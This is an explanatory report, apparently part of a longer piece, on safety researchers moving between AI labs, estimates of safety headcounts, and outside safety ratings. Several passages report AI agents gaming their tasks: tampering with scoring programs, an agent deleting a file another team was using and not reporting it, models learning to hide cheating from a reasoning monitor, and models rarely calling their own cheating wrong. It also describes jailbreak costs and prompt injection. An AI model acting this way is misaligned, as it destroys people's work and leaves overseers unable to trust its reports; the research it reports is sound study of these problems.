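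The people who left did not stay long at their next employers either. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes Metz as the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs. He and Zoph each left OpenAI after about seven months. Google made Zoph a vice president of research and, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), wanted his expertise for its Gemini models. OpenAI and Meta had more money, chips and customers than Thinking Machines, but could not keep three of its four departing co-founders for much more than a year. Their departures therefore reflect the market for famous researchers as much as conditions at Murati's company.

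Safe Superintelligence has lost one founder. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company, and Sutskever refused. Meta then hired Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive. In November of that year, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Gross had "in some sense" accepted the offer Sutskever had refused, and had been able to cash out part of his stake as a result. He said nobody else from the company had gone to Meta. Gross had worked in start-ups and investing before joining the lab, so the company lost a manager and fundraiser more than a scientist.

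If Sutskever is right, Safe Superintelligence has been much better at keeping its researchers than Thinking Machines, although it sells nothing and has fewer chips than the large labs. People who join a secretive company with no products may care less about quick money or seeing their work in use. The company's valuation also rose about sixfold in its first year, which gave early staff a financial reason to wait. But outsiders know so little about the company that a researcher could leave without their noticing.

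## Where safety specialists have moved, and what moved with them

The best-known moves by safety specialists are from OpenAI to Anthropic. These moves matter to the dispute over where specialists should work because it is uncertain whether the company they leave will find replacements and whether they can do the same work elsewhere.

### From Anthropic's founding to Superalignment

Only some of the seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were safety specialists. Daniela Amodei had run safety and policy, and Chris Olah had led research on interpretability, but Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Olah continued almost the same research at Anthropic. At OpenAI his group had traced how small sets of artificial neurons work together in models that recognise images, and by the end of 2021 he and his new colleagues had published the same kind of study on language models.

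OpenAI filled part of the gap within weeks by hiring Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its alignment research. In posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he later wrote that he joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research". According to OODA Loop, he worked on ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT, so the hire helped OpenAI's products as well as its safety research.

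In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. The amount was based on what OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it would not grow with later purchases. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the period.

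The team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to sources who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OODA Loop repeats a similar account from a team member, who said managers often refused requests for a fraction of the promised amount. The only figure is third-hand, from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. If that is right, the team had between a twentieth and a tenth of what it expected. If research output also grows with the square root of computing power, the shortage would have cut the team's output to between a fifth and a third of what it could have been. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, so any plan to provide most of the computing power in later years was never carried out.

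Sutskever announced his departure in the middle of May 2024, and Leike resigned a day or so later. Leike gave his reasons on 17 May in a series of posts, which *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the same day. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Bloomberg reported that day that OpenAI was merging the team into its wider research. Sutskever left on gentler terms, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", and founded a competitor a month later.

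Leike's account is fairly good evidence. He gave it before he announced a job with a competitor, other people described the same shortage of computing power, and OpenAI's non-disparagement terms still gave him a reason to keep quiet. But it is one side of a dispute about priorities, and he did not describe any release that OpenAI should have stopped.

By the end of May, Leike was at Anthropic. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) thought Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one. Leike said he was going "to continue the superalignment mission".

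John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over its alignment research after Leike left. He moved to Anthropic in August, becoming the second head of alignment OpenAI had lost in three months. Fortune (2024) quotes him as wanting "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He said explicitly that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research, though his departure is often presented alongside Leike's as a protest. He stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Murati's Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, while Leike remained there.

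### Whether half of them left

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, gave the most widely repeated count of the departures. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work), and that only about 16 remained by August 2024, a loss of nearly half.

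Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he was counting from outside the company, and he decided who belonged to the group. OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm or dispute the number, but the names in Goldman's article make it believable. She lists Schulman and seven other researchers, as well as Leike and Sutskever. Adding Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former colleague, brings the total to 12 of the 14.

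The loss was also much larger than normal turnover would explain. SignalFire's retention figures imply that OpenAI lost about 18 per cent of its engineers a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about four people between January and August, but Kokotajlo's group lost more than three times as many.

The count includes only people who were already there, so it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired or moved into the work that year. It also covers only researchers concerned with future, highly capable systems. Goldman notes that other staff worked on the safety of existing models, and that some former members of the Superalignment team continued similar projects elsewhere in the company. It is therefore wrong to shorten the finding, as people often do, to "half of OpenAI's safety staff left." Kokotajlo did not claim to know everyone's motives, but he thought people were "individually giving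 up" rather than leaving together.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for very capable AI. He resigned in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI broke up the team. According to Fortune (2024), the company's chief economist took over part of the team's work, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* notes that people who resigned in this period often cited changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety.

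In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had closed another team, Mission Alignment, created in September 2024, and transferred its seven members. Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026) that it had transferred the members. How much this mattered for safety depends on what the team did. Platformer describes its job as promoting OpenAI's mission. Ropek quotes an OpenAI description that sounds more like safety research: keeping systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo describes Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, which is doubtful, since seven people could hardly have replaced a research programme of that size.

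Andrea Vallone's departure was probably a bigger loss for OpenAI. In three years there, she founded the Model Policy research team and contributed to GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year she led research on how a model should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental illness. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and several families had sued. She joined Anthropic in January 2026 and reports to Leike. Her old team stayed at OpenAI, and Wired reported that it would temporarily answer to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

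Heidecke then left too, in July 2026. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation that came with his departure. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis. Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

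OpenAI presents these changes as a way to bring safety closer to the people who build models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company was training and releasing models much faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. Greg Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

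This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Shah's experience at DeepMind suggests that safety staff need to work closely with product teams to change anything. But Glaese is responsible both for advancing the research and for judging its safety, so a specialist who wants to delay a model now has to persuade someone with a stake in finishing it. Gizmodo fairly notes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI trimmed its safety procedures to release products faster. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who called the summer's departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The source was speaking of executives in general, while the chief revenue officer and other business leaders were also leaving, so the remark explains little about the safety staff.

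The sharpest dispute concerns Preparedness, the team that assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, telling reporters that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) accepted the denial and apologised for the article's first version. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team* but otherwise left the article unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

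The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff handle separate dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI also no longer has a head of preparedness, so Jain combines their findings alongside many other duties. These dangers therefore get less attention at the top, even if every specialist is still at work.

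### Moves towards OpenAI, and among other employers

OpenAI had hired that head of preparedness from Anthropic six months earlier. Aleksander Madry, who once held the job, moved to work on AI reasoning in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time to deal with them.

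Scandinaro is still at OpenAI. Fame Systems, citing the Financial Times, reports that the new assignment is the safety of self-improving AI, one of the company's most important problems. But Scandinaro had left a job at Anthropic to run a team, and ran it for less than half a year.

Most commentators rightly did not take Scandinaro's move as a sign that Anthropic neglects safety, since Scandinaro made no such complaint. The same caution should apply to Vallone's move to Anthropic. Many people took it as a judgment against OpenAI, but The Decoder reports no criticism of OpenAI by her.

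Weng, who has long experience of safety work at OpenAI, also returned there in July 2026, though her new team's work on recursive self-improvement is at least partly capabilities research.

Google DeepMind has lost safety specialists to Anthropic and METR, but it has also gained some. Neel Nanda, who leads its work on mechanistic interpretability, previously worked with Olah at Anthropic. Governments have also recruited from the labs. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the American equivalent in 2024 after some years at a non-profit. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, left for Anthropic in 2025, though her job there is to spread beneficial uses of AI, not to make models safe.

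Meta and xAI appear less often in such accounts. Summer Yue, who became director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The best-documented moves at xAI are departures. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on xAI's small safety team had recently announced they were leaving, without giving reasons. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left in 2025 to start a fund that supports safety research, but he had worked at xAI as an engineer, not a safety specialist.

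The table gives moves for which both employers and some public explanation are known.

| Person | Role before the move | From | To | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment researcher | DeepMind | OpenAI | January 2021 | Thought OpenAI was the best place for the research |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 | Disagreed with leaders about priorities |
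| John Schulman | Head of alignment | OpenAI | Anthropic | August 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment and do technical work |
| John Schulman | Alignment researcher | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | New opportunities, according to Anthropic |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety work | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab | Left November 2024 | Wanted something new after seven years |
| Nicholas Carlini | Security researcher | DeepMind | Anthropic | 2025 | Found it hard to publish on models' flaws |
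| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher on AI risk | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | November 2025 | Wanted to help write Claude's constitution |
| Andrea Vallone | Head of model policy research | OpenAI | Anthropic | January 2026 | Wanted to continue her research on model behaviour |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Member of a safety team | Anthropic | OpenAI | February 2026 | Saw severe risks and little time |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | July 2026 | Could not keep up a start-up's pace |
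| Joe Benton | Head of a safety research team | Anthropic | METR | August–September 2026 | Wanted outside scrutiny of companies |
| Josh Engels | Safety researcher | DeepMind | METR | By September 2026 | Thought models too unsafe to build their successors |

### What such a list leaves out

In the table, Anthropic gains five people and loses three, OpenAI gains three and loses four, and DeepMind gains nobody and loses three. These totals mean little because the table leaves out many hires. DeepMind's safety team has dozens of members, many of whom probably came from universities or from jobs at Google that no reporter was following.

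Journalists notice quarrels and people with senior titles, which most safety specialists do not have. Suppose 20 specialists move from one lab to another in a year, and 20 move the other way. If half of those leaving the first lab publicly explain why, but only a tenth of those leaving the second do, a list built from news reports will show ten moves in one direction and two in the other. The first lab will seem to be losing specialists to the second, even though they exchanged equal numbers.

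Press coverage of departures probably hurts OpenAI more than its competitors. It is the most famous of the labs, the first people to leave founded a rival, and each new resignation gives reporters a reason to list the earlier ones. Some of those reporters also have connections to declare. Platformer's writer, for example, tells readers that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms had the opposite effect, by keeping some critics quiet.

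Transfers inside a company are even easier to miss. When Madry moved from preparedness to reasoning, OpenAI lost a safety leader, though he stayed at the company. An engineer who switches from training models to monitoring them adds to the safety staff without anyone outside the company hearing of it. When a company closes a safety team, its members may keep doing safety work under a new manager or gradually move into building products. OpenAI has described only in general terms where the staff of its closed teams went.

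A better record would list everyone whose main job was safety on a given date, whether or not they were well known, and show where they worked and what they did a year later. Kokotajlo's count comes closest to this for OpenAI, and nobody has published an equivalent for Anthropic or DeepMind. The 2024 departures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI lost an unusual number of specialists that year, but the table is much weaker evidence that specialists as a whole prefer Anthropic.

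### What specialists can take with them

A specialist who changes jobs takes skill, judgement and knowledge of which experiments failed. Companies rarely publish their failures, so that knowledge can save a new team months. The specialist can also continue working on the same research questions if the new employer wants them answered. Confidential code, data and model weights have to stay with the old employer.

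Colleagues often follow a researcher who moves, as Jumper's did when he left DeepMind. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns, two of the researchers on Goldman's list, joined Leike at Anthropic, and Vallone later joined Leike's part of the company. This helps the specialists, because a group that already works well together does not have to start again.

Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its models on their last day of work. Those who join another frontier lab get different models of similar ability, but those who join a university or non-profit may get only what the public can use. When OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute, it said labs were in a unique position to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power. The grant is useful, but at Anthropic's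 average cost per employee it would pay about six people for a year.

Computing power also stays with the company, which decides how to use it. When a safety team loses its leader, the company may give the team's chips to a successor or use them for its next product. OpenAI did not say how much computing power the former Superalignment researchers had after May 2024. If the reports about their earlier share are right, they had little even before then.

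When a safety specialist leaves a company, the systems they built usually remain in use, such as a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens or a program that watches an AI agent for signs of misbehaviour. These systems become less reliable over time, because new models behave differently and attackers learn. The company needs somebody who understands each system well enough to update it, and that knowledge may have left with the specialist.

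Authority is harder to replace. Some of it comes with the post, so a successor to Heidecke can sit in the same meetings and object to the same releases. The rest comes from a person's history in the company. Sutskever and Schulman co-founded OpenAI, so colleagues would listen to them on matters outside their jobs. A new head of safety does not inherit that standing, and Schulman could not take much of it to Anthropic, where he was a recent arrival and the founders were seven other people. Such a move leaves safety specialists with somewhat less influence across the industry, even if all of them keep working.

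A company can also keep someone but remove their authority, as Scandinaro's case suggests. A count of staff would show no change at OpenAI between July and August 2026, although the company no longer had a senior employee whose whole job was to judge catastrophic risk.

### Scalable oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike's main subject, scalable oversight, shows fairly clearly what happens to research when its leaders move. It is the study of how people can supervise models that outperform them. A person who checks a model's work can reward good answers and correct bad ones during training. If the work is too long or difficult to check, the person may reward answers that only look good, and the model will learn to produce more of those.

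The Superalignment team's best-known study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, tested this with models standing in for people. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so the researchers let a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a model about as able as GPT-2 to do a task, and had it label new examples, with plenty of mistakes. They then trained GPT-4 on those faulty labels, and compared it with a GPT-4 trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the gap in performance that the strong model recovered:

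(strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 80 per cent with correct labels and 76 per cent with the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 80 per cent of the gap (16 ÷ 20). On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to that figure when the researchers trained it to favour its own confident answers over the labels. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task that matters more for training a real assistant.

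By August 2024 at least five of the study's twelve authors had left OpenAI, including both heads of the team. OpenAI continued to work on oversight, and in June 2024 it published a study of CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its criticisms to human ones 63 per cent of the time. Leike co-wrote the study, so it mostly reflects work the team had finished before he left.

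*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, from March 2025, is better evidence, because Leike had been gone for ten months. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong study and stayed, wrote it with colleagues. They again had a weaker model oversee a stronger one, using GPT-4o to watch for cheating on programming tasks by a model close to release. They found that the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. They also found that punishing the model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

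Anthropic had published research on scalable oversight since 2022, so Leike added to an existing effort. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research, in which AI models do some of the work. In June 2025 Leike, Burns and others published a method for training a model without human labels by having it look for answers consistent with one another. On several tests, the method did as well as training on correct answers.

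In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that combined two of Leike's subjects. Two researchers spent a week on a weak-to-strong problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Several copies of Claude, working as automated researchers, then recovered 97 per cent. The models under study were small and anyone can download them. When Anthropic used the best method to train one of its production models, it found no significant improvement.

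OpenAI kept a research programme on oversight after Leike left, and Anthropic gained a larger one. OpenAI might well have achieved more if he and his colleagues had stayed and received the computing power it had promised them, but nobody can measure that from outside.

The research each lab did afterwards also reflects what its researchers could take with them. The weak-to-strong method was public, so a group could repeat the experiment on the models it had. Baker and Gao's study depended on reading a frontier model's unedited reasoning, which OpenAI keeps from its customers. A researcher who left OpenAI could take the idea to Anthropic and try it on Claude, but only people still at OpenAI could use it to check whether OpenAI's next model was cheating.

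## How safety capacity is distributed now

Frontier labs do not regularly publish how many safety specialists they employ, so outsiders have made their own counts. One count puts the number at OpenAI at about 200, and another puts it at 15. Anyone deciding where to work needs to know which is more accurate, because one more person usually adds less to a large team than to a small one.

### Three counts of safety staff

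The best-known figure is "a rough estimate" by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4 per cent. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both numbers are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 between them.

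Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the field since 2022, gave much smaller figures for these teams. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. It did not list xAI. It put the worldwide total at 604 people, counting two half-time researchers as one person. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made "an intuitive guess".

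The third figure, that about 55 per cent of the people in AI safety work at Anthropic, comes from a narrower claim in an online forum discussion. A participant estimated Anthropic's share of "talent-weighted" safety people within effective altruism, giving more weight to researchers they rated highly. The estimate came from the participant's own spreadsheets, which other people had discussed but outsiders cannot check.

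Weighting by talent could not produce 55 per cent from McAleese's numbers, because each of the 40 researchers he counted at Anthropic would have to count about 17 times as much as the average researcher elsewhere. The participant must therefore have counted many more people at Anthropic, far fewer outside it, or both.

### Why the counts disagree

McAleese counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He left out people who do some safety work alongside another job, and he listed governance staff separately. The governance list has ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic, which must be an omission, since Anthropic also employs policy staff.

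Olson's definition is unclear. Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. A team that closes abusive accounts, or decides how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user, prevents harm and belongs in a broad count. OpenAI needs many such people because it has hundreds of millions of users, and this probably explains most of the gap between 15 and 200.

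Kokotajlo's count of about 16 AGI safety researchers remaining at OpenAI supports this explanation because it nearly matches McAleese's count of 15 a year later. Fortune (2024) described their work as developing techniques to keep a future AGI from posing catastrophic risks, which is close to McAleese's definition.

McAleese's numbers are still probably too low. One reader said DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that his new estimates for past years were always higher than his old ones, and inferred that he was missing a third to a half of the people now in the field. McAleese said he had revised the estimates because he had found more organisations and now assumed that each had employed its present number of staff since it was founded. That assumption affects only the estimates for earlier years, but his finding more organisations suggests there may be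 others he has missed.

The percentage also depends on which total is used. McAleese's 85 researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would be less than 1 per cent of Olson's 11,000 staff. But those 11,000 include salespeople and accountants, so the percentage falls whenever a company hires more of them. Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its staff in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 people on safety, their share of the company would nearly halve even if their work stayed the same.

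### How concentrated the field is

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share of a market and adding the results. The total is 1 if one company has the whole market and 0.25 if four companies split it equally.

On McAleese's count, with xAI at zero, Anthropic has 47 per cent of the safety researchers at the four companies Olson covers, DeepMind has 35 per cent and OpenAI has 18 per cent. The sum of the squared shares is 0.38. On Olson's count, OpenAI has 54 per cent, xAI has about 1 per cent, and Anthropic and DeepMind together have the rest. If Anthropic and DeepMind have 85 people each, the sum is 0.39. If Anthropic has 130 and DeepMind has 40, it is 0.42.

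The two counts give nearly the same concentration, but the largest safety staff is Anthropic's in McAleese's count and OpenAI's in Olson's. McAleese's ranking is also uncertain, because DeepMind would tie with Anthropic if it had 40 researchers, as one of his readers suggested.

The result changes much more when the count covers the whole field.

| Count | Who is in it | Largest employer | Its share | Sum of squared shares |
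|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, four labs | 85 technical researchers | Anthropic | 47% | 0.38 |
| Olson, four labs | About 373 safety staff | OpenAI | 54% | About 0.4 |
| McAleese, whole field | 604 technical researchers | UK AI Security Institute | 8% | 0.03 |
| Forum participant | Effective altruists, weighted by talent | Anthropic | 55% | At least 0.30 |

About 30 organisations of equal size would produce a sum of 0.03. Anthropic has 7 per cent of the people in McAleese's whole field, and the frontier labs he lists together have 15 per cent. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which also tests models, together have 100 people, more than the 90 at the labs. Most technical safety researchers therefore already work outside the labs, as supporters of the third view recommend.

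The figures for the labs alone are usually more relevant to the dispute about where to work, because only people inside a lab can routinely change a model before its release. On either count, these people are concentrated in three companies. The figures for the whole field matter more for judging the risk of groupthink. McAleese's are reassuring on that point, unlike the forum participant's, though the latter depend on one person's opinion of who is talented.

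### Computing power, publications and job postings

Headcount is only one part of safety capacity, and there is even less public information about the other parts. The only public figures for a safety team's computing power are for OpenAI's former Superalignment team. There are none for Anthropic or DeepMind, so an applicant cannot tell whether 30 researchers at DeepMind have more computing power than 40 at Anthropic.

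Published research is easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to estimate, from titles, how likely each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers was to be about safety. The OpenAI posts span ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. For DeepMind, whose papers in the sample date only from 2023, reclassifying one paper would change the share by a little over one point. Titles can also be misleading, and the work behind a blog post may have taken a week or a year.

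Selective publication is a bigger problem. Suppose a lab finishes 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. It publishes all 10 safety projects and 10 of the others, and keeps the other 80 secret because they would help competitors. Half of its publications are then about safety, but only a tenth of its research is. This would particularly inflate the apparent safety share of Anthropic's research if Anthropic publishes its safety findings more freely than its other work, as Carlini expected. DeepMind's stricter internal review could have the opposite effect by holding back papers on its models' flaws.

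Job postings show where companies want to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the positions labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 per cent a year earlier.

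Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety jobs as a separate category. They reported that OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, of which roughly 50 were in research. Safety research could only have been part of those 50, though OpenAI may have listed other safety jobs under engineering or policy. They also warn that one posting can lead to ten hires or none. The postings are good evidence that both companies were expanding sales much faster than research, but they do not show that either was neglecting safety.

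### Independent ratings

Several outside groups rate companies' safety practices, which avoids having to decide who counts as a safety specialist. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight companies on 35 indicators in its winter 2025 index. According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture*, none scored above C+, and all got a D or worse for their preparations against existential risk. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest, followed by DeepMind. Another group, SaferAI, rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

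Grades like these depend partly on what companies choose to publish, so a company can raise its grade by releasing an existing document. The detailed notes are more informative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. Anthropic used long virology tasks developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test whether the model could help people with little expertise make a biological weapon. It ran no tests for chemical weapons because it gave priority to biological ones. That choice may have been sensible, but it suggests that even a lab with one of the larger safety teams did not have enough people to test for everything.

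*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards and obtain reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no general method of breaking either for less than about $14,000. FAR.AI broke both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheapest model to break cost less than a hundredth as much as the most secure, or less than about $140.

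This is better evidence of capacity than a grade for policies, because people must build safeguards and keep repairing them as attackers learn. But it also reflects a company's decisions, since a company may have people who could build strong filters and choose not to use them, perhaps because the filters would annoy customers or slow the model down.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

Gray Swan, a security start-up, tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has results for 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another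 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Company | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
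| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The small differences near the top may be due to chance, because the error range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the best models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

These scores are weak evidence of how many safety specialists a company has. DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The size of either company's safety staff probably did not differ nearly as much between models.

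OpenAI's first place also came only months after it lost its head of safety systems and several other safety leaders. The benefits of their work may have lasted after they left, or the people who remained may have been good enough. Much of the improvement may also have come from people who are not safety specialists. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their files or fakes its results, so a company has a commercial reason to stop its models from cheating even if it does not care about catastrophe.

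The ranking changes with the test, too. Gray Swan also measures indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested earlier models on cybersecurity tasks, giving each model 475 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent of its runs and three OpenAI models in between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The difference between Opus 4.7 and the two OpenAI models that cheated least is small enough to be chance. Neither test alone is enough to conclude that one of these companies is better at preventing cheating than the other.

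The institute concluded that a model's training techniques, "including alignment training, and not just raw capability", substantially shape how it cheats, according to The Decoder. A low score is therefore some evidence that a company trained its model carefully, and a score above 50 per cent is fairly good evidence that it did not. Neither score shows how many people did the work. The institute's report on the AISI website adds that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. A company that wants to catch cheating therefore needs people or other systems to check what its agents did, rather than relying on the agents' own answers.

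Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which connects Gray Swan to the company that came first. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. There is no sign that any of this affected the results, and Gray Swan publishes its data for every model. But it keeps the test questions private to prevent companies from training on them, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the experiment.

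### Which companies have the least capacity for what they deploy

Of the companies in these counts, xAI has the clearest shortage of safety specialists. It releases models to the public with a reported two or three. Even if the count missed ten people, OpenAI would have about 15 times as many. EA Crux Project notes that xAI released Grok 4 without any safety documentation. xAI's later models did badly in both FAR.AI's test and Gray Swan's.

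Meta probably comes next, but there is less evidence for this. McAleese found only five people on the alignment and safety team of Meta's newly created superintelligence lab, though Meta offers its AI in apps that billions of people use. Meta also employs many people to moderate content, and a broad count of safety staff would include some of them.

McAleese lists no safety team at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but he searched mainly in English and could easily have missed one. All three have released models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. A company cannot withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards once people have copies, so it needs to do more safety work before release than a company that keeps control of its model. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic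 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names their developers as Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot.

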